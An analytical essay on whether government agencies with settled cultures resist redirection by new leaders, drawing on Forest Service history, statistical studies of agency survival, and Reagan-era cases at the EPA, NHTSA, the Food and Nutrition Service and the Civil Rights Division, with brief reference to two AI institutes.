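In the 1960s and 1970s the Forest Service came under pressure that Kaufman's rangers had not faced. Environmental groups objected to clearcutting, the practice of felling every tree in an area at once, and wanted the agency to give more weight to wildlife, wilderness and recreation. Congress made it unusually clear that it wanted the agency to change, passing the Wilderness Act in 1964, the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, the Endangered Species Act in 1973 and the National Forest Management Act in 1976.

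For a long time the rangers' outlook hardly changed. In the 1981 survey, led by the forestry scholar Ben Twight, 400 district rangers held views much like those of people who made a living from the forests and far from those of environmentalists. Twight blamed the methods Kaufman had described: hiring mainly from one profession, promoting from within and constant transfers. Mohai (1995) reports in *The Forest Service Since the National Forest Management Act* that Twight concluded the Service would rather lose political ground than compromise its values.

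It did lose ground. The 1969 act required the Service to publish the environmental effects of its proposals and to consult the public, which gave opponents grounds to sue. The Service also had to plan in interdisciplinary teams, so it hired wildlife biologists, archaeologists and economists. Few of them made decisions at first, but they argued with the foresters inside the agency. As lawsuits exposed inconsistencies between forests, the Service moved authority upward and rangers lost discretion. *Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger Thirty Years Later* (Tipple and Wellman, 1991) describes how environmental law and public involvement opened up a relatively closed system. The studies Mohai introduces make a strong case that the courts and Congress were major causes of change.

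When Brown and Harris repeated the 1981 questions in the summer of 1990, they got very different answers. On a scale from 1 (favorable) to 5 (unfavorable), the average district ranger's view of producing more wood had gone from 2.35 to 3.91, and of livestock grazing from 2.23 to 3.06. On a seven-point scale running from environmental protection to economic growth, rangers had moved from 4.70 to 2.57, toward environmental protection. The rangers of 1990 had served for 20.5 years on average, so most had spent long careers inside the system that was supposed to keep such views out. Either they had changed their minds or the Service had never fully persuaded them.

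The ranks continued to agree with each other even as their views changed. Brown and Harris compared rangers with forest supervisors and found no statistically significant difference on any question in 1981 or 1990, though with only 57 and 70 supervisors in the samples, they could have missed small differences. Over those nine years, the views of both ranks moved a long way in the same direction, which suggests that a cohesive workforce can change its views together as well as keep them.

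Rangers' views did not determine how much timber the Service sold. Harvests in the 1980s were at or near record levels, and members of Congress from timber states pressed to keep them there, so culture does not fully explain the delay. The boom ended through a court order rather than a change of heart among rangers. In 1991 a federal judge in Seattle blocked new timber sales across much of the northern spotted owl's habitat until the Service produced a lawful plan to protect the bird, and harvests fell sharply during the 1990s.

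By then the agency had much less control over its own work than when Kaufman visited. Apple cites a 1995 study which found that local coalitions favoring recreation and scenery influenced the agency's planning decisions more than Congress or its own national office did. This fits Fleischman's argument fairly well. In 2002 the U.S. Forest Service's *The Process Predicament* described, under the heading "Caught in a Bind", how laws, regulations and the agency's own procedures were affecting its management of the forests. The Service might have kept more control over how the change happened if it had compromised in the 1970s, though this can't be tested.

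The Forest Service was never in much danger of disappearing. In 2000 it still had its old name and was still part of the Department of Agriculture, and it managed 191 million acres, more than three times what it started with in 1905.

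## Do older agencies survive better? Theory and counts

The Forest Service has lasted since 1905, through large changes in its staff's daily work. Scholars of government long assumed that such longevity was normal and that agencies become harder to abolish as they age. If they were right, new governments came to power when the two AI institutes were most vulnerable, whatever the institutes' staff believed about the work. Later counts of agencies in the United States suggest that an agency is fairly safe in its first year or so, that its risk of abolition then rises for several years, and that the risk falls again for agencies that survive this period. It is much less clear whether age itself makes the survivors safer.

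### Why age might protect

The idea that older organizations survive better got its best-known name in 1965, when the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe wrote of a "liability of newness". People in a new organization have to learn jobs that nobody has done there before, partly by making mistakes. They work with strangers and don't yet know whom to trust. The organization also lacks the settled relations with potential users that its older rivals have.

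A government agency's survival probably depends most on its relations with outsiders. When a farm program has run for twenty years, farmers have planned around its payments and have a member of Congress who takes their calls. The political scientist Theodore Lowi concluded that "the longer agencies survive, the more likely they are to continue to survive".

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who studied organizations much as ecologists study species, reached a similar result by another route in 1984. They argued that customers, courts and legislatures favor organizations that do the same thing reliably and can account for it afterwards. Organizations achieve this through routines, which also make them hard to change. Older organizations have had longer to settle into their routines, so they are more likely to last and less able to do something new. An organization that changes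 something central, such as its goals, has to relearn how to operate and is for a while nearly as fragile as a new one. On this theory, an old agency would resist redirection, and a minister who did redirect it would make it more likely to close.

The economist Anthony Downs focused more on the people inside agencies. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) sorts officials by what they want. Climbers want power, income and prestige, and will change jobs to get them. Conservers want to keep what they have, so they fear change. Zealots care about one narrow cause and often start new bureaus. Climbers join a bureau while it is growing, because growth brings promotions. When growth slows, they leave or give up, and conservers come to dominate.

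In *Inside Bureaucracy*, Downs (1967) stated as a general law that organizations grow more conservative as they get older, unless they go through very rapid growth or turnover. Both AI institutes were hiring quickly when their governments changed, so the exception may apply to them.

Downs's old bureau is less admirable than one with Wilson's sense of mission, because its officials resist a minister's new program to defend their own security and convenience. Downs also thought that, as bureaus age, officials care less about performing their functions well and more about keeping the organization going. Such officials might give up much of the old work to keep the office open, as Selznick's account of the Tennessee Valley Authority would also suggest. Downs was sure that the office usually would stay open. He wrote of bureaus, as of politicians, that "few die and none retire", but he had not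 counted how many bureaus closed.

### The counts

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman took the agencies that belonged to federal executive departments in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. About 15 percent no longer existed.

This figure is easier to compare with other studies as a hazard rate, the chance that an agency that exists at the start of a year will end during that year. If the rate, h, was the same every year, the share of agencies left after fifty years is (1 − h)^50. Setting this equal to 0.85 gives an h of about 0.0032, or 0.3 percent a year. At that rate, it would take more than two centuries to lose half of the agencies.

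Kaufman admitted that his sample overstates how often agencies survive, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen 2010). He used two snapshots, so he missed any agency that opened and closed between them, such as one that ran from 1935 to 1943. Lewis (2002) adds in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman left out agencies that closed before 1923 and studied only executive department agencies, which may last longer than independent ones.

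Kaufman's comparison of two dates fifty years apart leaves out agencies that began and ended in between. Boin and colleagues traced 63 organizations that the federal government set up during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. More than half lasted no longer than twelve years, so they are among those left out. Only 16 still existed in 2007.

Lewis, a political scientist, avoided the problem by following agencies from their first year. He used the United States Government Manual, the government's official directory, to list those created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies and offices too small for the manual to mention. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 had ended. His article gives this as 62 percent, but the correct figure is 59 percent, which he used later. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so the hazard rate was about 3.8 percent a year, some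 twelve times Kaufman's. At that rate, 14 percent of agencies would survive fifty years, compared with 85 percent at Kaufman's rate.

The manual also lists agencies outside any department. It described 142 agencies as independent at some point between 1935 and 2011, and 74 of those had ended by 2011, according to *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018).

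| Agencies | How many ended | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| In executive departments in 1923, followed to 1973 | about 15% | 0.3% |
| Created 1946–1997, followed to 1997 | 251 of 426 | 3.8% |
| Created 1933–1936, followed to 2007 | 47 of 63 | 2.5% |
| Independent agencies listed 1935–2011 | 74 of 142 | 1.5% |

The rates in the last three rows are the number of endings divided by the agency-years in each study. Each rate combines young and old agencies, so the rates don't show whether age helps an agency survive. Lewis's list also has no evidence on very old agencies, because no agency on it could be older than 52.

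### How the danger changes with age

Existing theories gave opposite answers. If Downs and Lowi were right, the hazard would be highest just after an agency opened and would fall from then on. Scholars who study how legislators design agencies had reason to expect it to rise instead, because an agency is safest while the coalition that created it holds power, and coalitions fall apart. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed another shape, which they derived from what a politician can find out about an agency. Their model has these steps:

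1. A politician creates an agency without knowing how well it will serve her. She knows only how much trouble the average agency causes.
2. Some trouble consists of defections, when the agency acts against her wishes. The rest consists of failures, when it botches something that it and she both wanted done. Incidents of either kind are rare and come at random, at an average rate that differs between agencies. If an agency's rate is r incidents a year, the chance of exactly k incidents in t years is e^(−rt) × (rt)^k / k!, the Poisson distribution.
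3. Each incident costs her something, and some cost more than others. She keeps a running score, S(t) = Z(t) − ct, where Z(t) is everything the agency has cost her after t years and c is what an average agency costs per year. A quiet year lowers the score, and a scandal makes it jump.
4. Closing the agency is expensive, and she can't undo it. She therefore waits until the score passes a threshold that lies somewhat above the cost of closure. The extra margin is the value to her of waiting to learn more.
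5. She closes the agency the first time its score crosses the threshold.

In an invented example, a mayor scores each agency by the total embarrassment it has caused her, minus the 1 point a year that an average agency causes. She closes any agency whose score passes 6. In year two, food poisoning at a restaurant the city's kitchen inspectors had passed causes 4 points of embarrassment, which puts the inspectorate's score at 2. A bribery case in year four causes 5 more, for a score of 5. Another incident in year five causes 3, the score reaches 7, and she closes the inspectorate. If it had instead gone ten years without an incident, its score would be −10, and she would keep it open after a 15-point scandal.

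The hazard starts at zero because incidents take time to accumulate. It rises as the troublesome agencies reach the threshold, then falls once most of them are gone and the rest have built up credit. Some agencies never reach the threshold.

In this model, older agencies are safer because politicians have had time to learn about them and have already closed many of the bad ones. An agency's rate of trouble does not change with age, and agencies have no culture. Politicians can only close an agency or leave it alone, so the model does not cover redirection.

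Carpenter and Lewis tested how the hazard, the risk that a surviving agency ends, changes with age. They used 398 agencies from Lewis's list, excluding those always meant to be temporary, and 227 of the 398 had ended. The raw hazard curve starts low, peaks at about five years and then declines unevenly, with a bump at 28 years that rests on few agencies. They then fitted a family of curves in which a parameter above 1 means the hazard only falls and a parameter below 1 means it rises and then falls. The estimate was 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05.

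The age at which the hazard peaks is less certain. The fitted curves put it somewhere between 5 and 12 years. A more flexible method, which estimates each year of age separately, puts it at year two or year five, with no clear difference between the two. The paper's abstract gives five years and its conclusion gives twelve. In the year-by-year estimates, the odds of closure were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, but that difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the hazard does not simply fall from the first day.

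The study of independent agencies supports it. In van Witteloostuijn and colleagues' simplest model, the yearly risk at ages three to nine was more than three times the risk in the first three years and about four times the risk after eighteen. In their fuller models, the oldest agencies' advantage is about half as large, but the lower risk in the first three years remains.

They suspect that founding presidents explain much of this pattern. A president rarely closes an agency he has just created, so the risk of closure comes mostly under a successor, and in their data it made little difference whether the successor came from the same party. The risk was greatest when there were already many competing agencies. Once the number of independent agencies passed 66, as it did in 1973, each additional one made closure more likely for the rest. They call their account of why young agencies are vulnerable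 speculative, but the pattern they found fits poorly with a simple liability of newness, because an agency in its second year may be safer than one in its sixth, even though it has had less time to win supporters.

Both AI institutes faced new leaders unusually early, at an age when most agencies still have a protector. They turned three in November 2026, which is about the age at which the risk of closure rises in these studies. But neither would be likely to appear in the figures, because the 2018 study left out offices inside departments, reasoning that they close much more easily than independent agencies.

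### Politics and law instead of age

Lewis thought that political turnover was one of the main reasons agencies end. In his 2002 estimates, an agency's hazard of abolition was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the one in office when it was created. When control of the House and the White House passed completely from one party to the other, the hazard more than tripled. These results cover only abolition, not whether surviving agencies obey a new president.

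Political turnover doesn't explain every closure, because politicians also close agencies they like. Boin and colleagues found that 83 percent of the New Deal organizations that ended did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, the same party that had created them. Some were relief bodies for the poor and unemployed, which had less to do as the Depression lifted.

The legal basis of an agency may matter more than either its age or its enemies. Congress can design an agency so that presidents have few ways to control it, and Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, estimated how much longer such agencies last. Compared with a similar agency that lacked the feature in question, an agency lasted:

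- about 1.6 times as long if a statute had created it;
- about 1.5 times as long if its leaders served fixed terms, though this estimate is imprecise;
- about 3 times as long if the law limited how many of its leaders could come from one party, which applied to only 23 agencies;
- about 4 times as long if it could bypass the White House's normal review of its budget.

Many agencies have several of these features, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. Part of the effect arises because a president can undo an executive order alone but needs Congress to undo a statute. Lewis also argues that Congress is less inclined to close insulated agencies. Presidents change every four or eight years and may move an agency's policy a long way each time, while the political center of Congress shifts slowly. An agency that the president can't redirect should therefore stay closer to what Congress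 wants. Harry Truman, then a senator, made a similar argument for giving control of the waterways to an independent commission: "Transportation should be no political football." Lewis had to assume that insulated agencies stay closer to Congress's wishes because he couldn't measure their policies.

If he is right about the law, age can look protective when it isn't. Suppose a government founds equal numbers of two kinds of agency. Those with a statute have a constant hazard of 2 percent a year, and those without have a constant 6 percent. The average hazard starts at 4 percent, then falls to about 3.2 percent after twenty years and about 2.5 percent after fifty. It falls because the agencies without a statute close sooner and make up a shrinking share of the survivors, while each agency's own hazard stays the same.

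Carpenter and Lewis controlled for whether an agency was created by statute and still found that the hazard of termination rose and then fell with age, so legal origin can't explain the whole pattern. Other lasting differences between agencies could also contribute, including culture, which none of these studies measured.

The New Deal evidence gives less support to the legal explanation. Organizations that Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average, against 23 for the others, but Boin and colleagues found no detectable effect of the law after allowing for other differences. Some kinds of independence made survival less likely at first and more likely later. Organizations run by a board or commission were at greater risk than others for about their first six and a half years and at less risk after that. For organizations outside any existing agency, the change came at about five and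 a half years. These results suggest that the same feature can endanger a young agency and protect an older one, but the turning points may not hold elsewhere because the study covered only 63 organizations, all founded in an economic crisis.

Among the independent agencies, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues ranked legal origins from strongest to weakest as statute, reorganization plan, executive order and departmental order, and each step down raised the risk of closure by more than half. An institute that a commerce secretary sets up by announcement falls in the weakest category. A statute would probably have protected the British institute less, because, as Lewis argues of two-party parliamentary systems in general, legal protection is weaker where a government with a majority can easily pass a new law.

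### What counts as the end of an agency

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. It abolished the Bureau of Mines, which dated from the early twentieth century, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months. It also abolished the National Biological Service, which was about two years old, but most of the staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. The Survey, founded in 1879, survived. Researchers who count only abolitions would record the Bureau and the Service the same way, even though most of the Bureau's work stopped and most of the Service's continued.

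Researchers have to decide what counts as the end of an agency. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, its location in government and its functions all changed. A new name alone was not enough, so by his rule the American AI institute, which is still in NIST, has not ended. He treated the National Archives as a new agency in 1949, when it moved into another organization with a new name and added duties. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues disagreed because it kept the same leader, building and staff. They point out that Lewis's criteria produce more births and deaths than theirs, which could explain some of the spread in the hazard rates.

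Abolishing an agency can strengthen its work or raise its status. The federal government closed four narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration, so the count includes four deaths in a year when drug enforcement gained strength. In 1974 Congress replaced the Commodity Exchange Authority, a small and heavily criticized regulator in the Agriculture Department, with a new independent commission and moved the staff across. *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability* (Libgober 2020) cites this case as an example of abolition as a reward.

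Libgober tried to avoid the dispute over definitions by tracking employees. He used federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 to compare the staff of abolished agencies with similar employees elsewhere, focusing on agencies that ended after a widely noticed failure. In most cases, the staff were no more likely than those employees to leave government, and their pay did not suffer. People who keep working together can take their habits with them, so a culture might outlive the agency that formed it.

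The Renegotiation Board is one of his exceptions. Congress created it in 1951 to recover excess profits from defense contractors. By the early 1970s it was understaffed, mostly pursued small firms, and had a huge backlog, but Congress kept renewing it. Then a combative member named Goodwin Chase exposed its failings, and President Carter made him chairman. The Board began to recover more money, industry lobbyists worked against it, and Congress let its funding run out in March 1979. Opponents said that better purchasing rules had made it obsolete. Libgober thinks, as observers argued at the time, that it may have closed partly because it had started to do its job, which would mean that neglecting its mission had helped it survive.

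Agencies can also outlast their missions. Lewis notes that his total would be higher if he had included agencies whose missions changed so much that they became fundamentally different bodies. None of these studies counted such agencies, though they are the cases that matter most for political redirection.

The nearest measure comes from van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, who used the purposes each independent agency listed in the manual. Agencies that changed their stated purposes in the two years before Congress changed their legislation, or in the same year, were more likely to close. Those that changed them within two years afterwards were much less likely to close. One reason may be that an agency has to stay open for a while after a new law before it can adapt to it. But the result also fits the view that many long-lived agencies last because they wait for instructions and then follow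 them. The manual can't show how far they followed them, since an agency can add a new purpose to its entry without changing what its staff do.

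## The opposing view: elected leaders can redirect agencies whatever their culture

Counts of an agency's inspections, fines or lawsuits reflect its staff's daily work better than the purposes listed in a government directory. In the 1980s American political scientists began assembling such counts to see whether they changed when a new president took office. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven federal agencies through the last years of Jimmy Carter's presidency and the first years of Ronald Reagan's, and found that all seven responded to political pressure.

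Reagan took office in January 1981 wanting less regulation, less spending on the poor and narrower civil rights enforcement. Some of the agencies involved had spent a decade or more doing the opposite. In most of the cases that researchers have examined closely, he still got much of what he wanted, and the permanent staff generally went along. This is evidence against the idea that a settled culture lets an agency resist a new president's direction.

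### Ways round a culture

Franklin Roosevelt supposedly compared changing anything in the Navy to punching a feather bed. Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, tells the story to show how presidents and scholars alike saw the matter until about 1980, when most of them thought that permanent officials had the upper hand. Golden, a political scientist, interviewed career officials, the staff who stay on when presidents change, about the Reagan years. She describes a set of methods that Richard Nixon had tried first and that Reagan used much more fully:

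- Reagan chose appointees because they agreed with him, where earlier presidents had often picked people with ties to an agency's clients. He did this far down the hierarchy, since a president could fill more than 2,300 posts below the top ranks.
- His budget office told some agencies how much money they would get and how many people to lay off.
- A unit of the same office checked proposed regulations against the president's program. Its first director under Reagan, James Miller, said that among the people it aimed to influence were the middle-ranking officials who write the drafts.
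- Appointees could demote or transfer officials, give their work to somebody else, or hand each of them one piece of a job without explaining the whole.

A president can redirect an agency without changing its culture, because staff affect policy through the decisions they make, and appointees can take those decisions away. Officials at the Food and Nutrition Service, the part of the Agriculture Department that runs food stamps and school lunches, believed strongly in both programs. Reagan's appointees thought the food stamp regulations too generous and didn't trust the people who had written them, so they hired an outside consultant to write new ones. They also disliked a study that found good results from the Service's program for poor mothers and young children. An appointee rewrote the study's introduction without involving career officials, and the Service printed only a handful of copies.

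Appointees at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, seldom rejected a proposal outright. Instead, they sent it back for more research. When the staff proposed requiring hooks for child restraints, at an estimated dollar per car, the agency's head, Raymond Peck, kept asking for a hook that cost ninety-seven cents. The appointees were stalling, which politicians usually accuse officials of doing to outlast them.

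Appointees can also discourage disagreement by demoting career officials, since even officials who believe in a program like food stamps depend on their salaries. The Carter administration had promoted four career officials at the Food and Nutrition Service to the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of the civil service. Reagan's appointees suspected them of loyalty to Carter and took the rank away from three. Their colleagues noticed and became careful about what they said in meetings.

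Much of the obedience was sincere, however. Career officials repeatedly told Golden that they should give their advice and then carry out the decision. One official whom she quotes from another scholar's work expected changes because "there's been an election and nobody elected me". This view of the job is lasting, shared and learned at work, so it is part of organizational culture as Wilson defined it, and it helps the president. A civil service with strong professional standards may be easier to redirect than one without them, and this was probably true of Kaufman's rangers.

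Presidents have probably grown stronger since. *The Making of Presidential Administration* (2024), an article in the Harvard Law Review, describes a recent constitutional transformation after which a change of president amounts to "regime change". Congress might in principle counter the president's influence, but it has trouble acting in unison. Clinton and colleagues (2014) surveyed nearly 2,000 executives in 128 federal agencies and bureaus between 2007 and 2009. Executives reported less congressional influence, relative to the White House's, where more committees shared oversight. These are impressions under a single president, but they suggest that an agency overseen by many committees may respond mainly to the White House.

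### Which tool matters most

Wood and Waterman compared several kinds of political pressure and found that appointments mattered more than budgets, new laws, signals from Congress or reorganizations. One likely reason is that appointments take effect faster. A new agency head can refuse to sign a lawsuit on her first day, while a budget cut has to wait for Congress and the next financial year.

Golden's interviews provide rough evidence that an appointed head can redirect an agency without budget cuts. NHTSA's operating budget fell from $259 million in 1979 to $211 million by the end of Reagan's presidency, and its highway safety budget from $17 million to $4.5 million. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which sues over discrimination in voting, schools, housing and jobs, had no layoffs, and its budget rose in every year but one, yet its policy also changed sharply. All the career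 lawyers who answered Golden's questionnaire said that the division's appointed head, William Bradford Reynolds, had more influence over it than anyone else, including the president.

Reynolds was an unusual appointee. He had almost no experience of civil rights law, but most of the career lawyers agreed that he had mastered it within a year. He worked until late at night, personally reviewed much of what they planned to file in court, and stayed for seven years, when officials at his level typically stay for 22 months. The Food and Nutrition Service, by contrast, had four administrators in eight years. All ten officials Golden surveyed there rated one of them, Sam Cornelius, as having slight influence or none, and they told her that he fell asleep in meetings. Six of the ten said the White House budget office had a great deal of influence. Appointments therefore seem to be a powerful tool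 mainly when the appointee is good at the job.

Adding more appointees can even weaken control. Lewis (2009) points to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had far more political appointees in management than other agencies of its size, partly because presidents used the posts to reward supporters. It became less competent and harder to control. In earlier work on the president's own executive office, Lewis (2005) found some preliminary evidence that presidents add more appointees where an agency's preferences differ from theirs. If presidents send extra appointees wherever they expect resistance, agencies with many appointees may look more resistant than others, even though the appointees are reducing that resistance.

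The main objection to Wood and Waterman's evidence is that an agency's output can change without any change in its staff's views. An agency files fewer lawsuits if its lawyers stop proposing them, or if they propose as many as ever and an appointee refuses to sign. A president may not care which it is, but the difference matters after the appointee leaves, because staff who never changed their minds can go back to their old work at once.

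### Clean air, month by month

This seems to have happened at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, studied the agency's clean-air work from 1977 to 1985, three years before he published with Waterman. He counted how often the agency monitored air pollution and how often it took action against polluters each month. His statistical method, known as a Box-Tiao model, uses a series' own past to work out how it would probably have continued, and then estimates how far it moved off that path after a known event. Wikisum's *Wood*, a set of old student notes on the article, gives the sequence:

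- January 1981: Reagan took office. Enforcement jumped at once and stayed high for several months, while he was filling the top posts with opponents of regulation.
- October 1981: a new budget year began, with deep cuts that Congress had approved. Enforcement fell.
- March 1983: the agency's head, Anne Gorsuch, resigned under attack from Congress. Enforcement shot back up to its 1980 level and went on rising.

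The staff were apparently trying to get as much done as possible before the cuts came. Wood concluded that elected institutions have limited influence over an agency with substantial resources and the zeal to use them, and that such an agency can even move its output in the opposite direction from what its superiors want.

Studies using yearly figures had missed this. Suppose an agency carries out 100 inspections a month in 1980, 120 a month for the first nine months of 1981, and 40 a month from then through the end of 1982. Its monthly average for 1981 is (9 × 120 + 3 × 40) / 12, which is 100. A researcher with yearly figures sees 100, 100 and 40, and concludes that the agency obeyed after a short delay, when it had first increased inspections for nine months. These numbers are invented, but when Wood converted his own data to yearly figures, the EPA looked very responsive to Reagan.

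It is harder to say how much of this was due to culture. Gorsuch did not take over until May 1981, so the staff had no new chief to defy for the first few months of Reagan's term. The recovery in 1983 also came when Reagan, under pressure from Congress, brought back William Ruckelshaus, the agency's respected first head. A believer in political control could argue that the EPA was simply following its new superiors. Wood reportedly answers that enforcement rose by more than Congress's wishes could explain.

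In Wood's figures, the staff's zeal kept enforcement up for about eight months despite the appointments, until budget cuts brought it down. But the staff's convictions evidently survived two years of tight budgets. *Are You Tough Enough*, a history of the agency in this period, describes how current and former employees banded together to resist Reagan's plans. Former employees are useful in such a campaign because an appointee can't demote them.

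### Economists and the antitrust agencies

Antitrust law lets the federal government sue companies that fix prices, monopolize a market or plan a merger that would reduce competition. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission enforce it. In the 1980s both agencies followed a conservative program, and many people credited or blamed Reagan for it.

The political scientist Marc Allen Eisner, in *Antitrust and the Triumph of Economics*, argues that economists did more than Reagan to change antitrust enforcement. After the Second World War, economists at the Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission went from assisting the lawyers to having a decisive say in which cases to bring. When academic economists changed their theories about competition in the 1960s and 1970s, the new theories reached the agencies through the economists who worked there. The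 agencies were already enforcing the law conservatively when Reagan became president. A 1990 article by Eisner and Kenneth Meier found that the growing role of economists explained the change in the Antitrust Division's cases better than Reagan's election did.

A trend that began before an election can be mistaken for the winner's work. Suppose an agency brings 60 merger cases in 1970, 50 in 1975, 40 in 1980 and 30 in 1985, and a new president takes office after 1980. The caseload fell by ten every five years both before and after he took office, so he did not change the trend. But the first three figures average 50, so comparing that average with the 1985 figure would make it look as if he had cut the caseload by 40 percent.

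The objection to this account is that economists could not promote themselves. Presidents appoint the people who run both antitrust agencies, and some of those appointees chose to give economists more power. Also, if a president likes where an agency is heading, we don't learn whether he could have reversed it. The antitrust agencies are therefore weak evidence that professional norms can defeat a president, but better evidence that a profession can redirect an agency by itself and that its members outside government can be the source of the change. Wilson noticed the rivalry between lawyers and economists at the Federal Trade Commission but treated it mostly as an internal matter.

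### Four agencies under one president

Golden interviewed 70 of the 78 current and former career officials she approached about how they had behaved under Reagan. She chose his presidency because it was the case most likely to provoke resistance, and she chose four agencies from which he wanted a marked change of policy. All 70 officials had joined their agency before Reagan took office, and nearly all held senior grades. She also interviewed nine outsiders and appointees from other administrations. Most of the interviews took place in 1990 and 1991. She sorted the officials' behavior into categories from the economist Albert Hirschman and his successors: leaving ("exit"), objecting ("voice"), willing cooperation ("loyalty"), and going along without conviction ("neglect").

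Congress created NHTSA in 1966. Its engineers, lawyers and economists had long disagreed with one another, and Golden heard them described as "car nuts" rather than crusaders. Their biggest fight under Reagan was over a Carter-era rule that would have required air bags or automatic seat belts in all new cars. About a dozen officials lobbied Peck to keep it, and a few argued angrily with him on the Sunday when he decided to scrap it, but they stopped after that. Many of them thought that Joan Claybrook, who ran the agency under Carter, had rushed out too many rules. They also remembered 1974, when Congress killed an unpopular regulation that kept cars from starting until the occupants fastened their seat belts. These experiences had made them cautious, which suited Reagan because he wanted the agency to do little.

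The Food and Nutrition Service, which dates from 1969, is the hardest of these cases for the cultural explanation. Its senior officials had much of what Wilson would have looked for. Several had come from the Peace Corps or the Public Health Service, they agreed that their job was to get food to people who needed it, and eight of the ten who filled in the questionnaire were Democrats. They still complied, partly because they had few other job options. Most were general managers, and other welfare agencies had stopped hiring. Some also thought, at least at first, that the programs would benefit from tighter cost control.

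By contrast, the Civil Rights Division's roughly 150 lawyers argued with Reynolds in person and in writing for years. One had to defend the view that prisoners are entitled to soap. A hundred staff members signed a petition calling for an appointee to resign over a memo about black schoolchildren. Golden estimates that at least 25 lawyers left in protest during the Reagan years, but this is a reconstruction from interviews and letters, and total departures were 24 in both 1978 and 1982. Once Reynolds had decided how to handle a case, however, the lawyers who stayed argued it as he wanted and tried to win. Golden found no sign that anyone had lost a case on purpose. Over time, many stopped proposing lawsuits they knew he would refuse.

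The remaining agency Golden studied was the EPA. Hahn's *The Politics and Religion of Clean Air* dates its founding to the end of 1970, so three of the four agencies were founded within about four years of each other.

| Agency | Age in January 1981 | Main occupations | Response to Reagan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Division | 23 | Lawyers | Argued hard, then obeyed or left |
| NHTSA | 14 | Engineers, lawyers, economists | Mostly complied |
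| Food and Nutrition Service | 11 | General managers | Mostly complied |
| EPA | 10 | Scientists, engineers, lawyers | Raised clean-air enforcement until the budget fell |

The youngest of the four agencies resisted while the two slightly older ones did not, which doesn't fit the view that age alone decides the matter. The comparison is loose, because the evidence on the EPA comes from Wood's counts and the evidence on the other three comes from Golden's interviews. The oldest agency also resisted most openly, which could suggest that age does help agencies resist.

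Golden has evidence against that reading. In 1969, when the Civil Rights Division was about as old as NHTSA and the Food and Nutrition Service were in 1981, 65 Justice Department lawyers signed a petition against Nixon's policy of delaying school desegregation. Many of the division's senior lawyers under Reagan had been junior lawyers there at the time. The petition also reduces the risk of circular argument, because it shows a habit of speaking up long before Reynolds arrived. *How Liberal Are Bureaucrats*, which reports interviews with 200 senior officials in 1982, reduces that risk too. Years before Golden began her work, it classed the EPA and the Civil Rights Division as "activist" agencies and the Agriculture Department, which includes the Food and Nutrition Service, as "traditional." These are only labels, and the second covers the whole Agriculture Department, but they match what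 Golden found.

Newness also affected whether staff stayed. The division's Special Litigation Section, which handled prisons and other institutions, worked in a developing area of law. Its lawyers were younger than their colleagues, more zealous and less steeped in the division's traditions. Of the 18 who worked there in 1979, two remained by 1984. At the Food and Nutrition Service, the largest group to leave came from a fairly new research office, after the appointees had altered the study of mothers and children. Most of its researchers had doctorates and could find university jobs. People in both offices objected at least as strongly as their longer-serving colleagues, but they had less to lose by leaving. The AI institutes are also young and employ specialists whom other employers want, so their dissenters may be more likely to leave than to keep objecting for long.

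The main objection to Golden's study is that four agencies are too few to separate the many possible causes of their behavior. The Civil Rights Division differed from the two compliant agencies in its profession, its politics and its record of winning in court. It also had no layoffs, and its chief enjoyed debate and didn't punish staff for arguing with him. NHTSA's staff were worried about their jobs, and the Food and Nutrition Service's had watched colleagues lose their rank. The lawyers may have spoken up because of their culture, or because it was safe. The interviewees were also recalling events up to ten years old, and Golden did not measure whether policy changed. She concludes that agency culture mattered, but writes of the president's tools that "nothing was as powerful a determinant of bureaucratic behavior".

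### Stopping work and starting it

Wilson's premises imply that it is easier to stop an agency's work than to make it do new work, and believers in political control can accept that too. Reagan mostly wanted his agencies to do less. Golden points out that working slowly, the usual tactic of unhappy officials, was useless to the civil rights lawyers because the administration wanted slow enforcement. Wood and Waterman's results come from the same years, so they may be better evidence of a president's power to reduce an agency's activity than of his power to build something that the staff don't believe in.

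An administration that needs skilled work can suffer badly if career staff hold back or it shuts them out. Peck scrapped the air-bag rule without letting the career staff write the order, and in 1983 the Supreme Court threw out his decision as arbitrary and capricious. The staff had opposed the decision, but they told Golden that they could have written an order that would have survived. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2015) models this trade-off. In the model, the president's policy initiative replaces that of officials, although the two together produce more effort than either alone. Officials who care most about policy often quit when the president takes over, rather than carry out policies they dislike. A president can therefore get the policy he wants but end up with a weaker agency.

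Some officials may also do the work badly. In the America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp*, appointees from Donald Trump's first term say that career staff at the Education Department drafted politically sensitive regulations that no court would uphold or that departed from the department's goals. The appointees say they therefore had to write most of the regulations themselves. The institute supports Trump and gives the appointees' side, and the staff might say that they were giving honest legal advice. But even on the appointees' account, most career employees carried out their orders, and the appointees used the same remedy as Reagan's appointees had at the Food and Nutrition Service.

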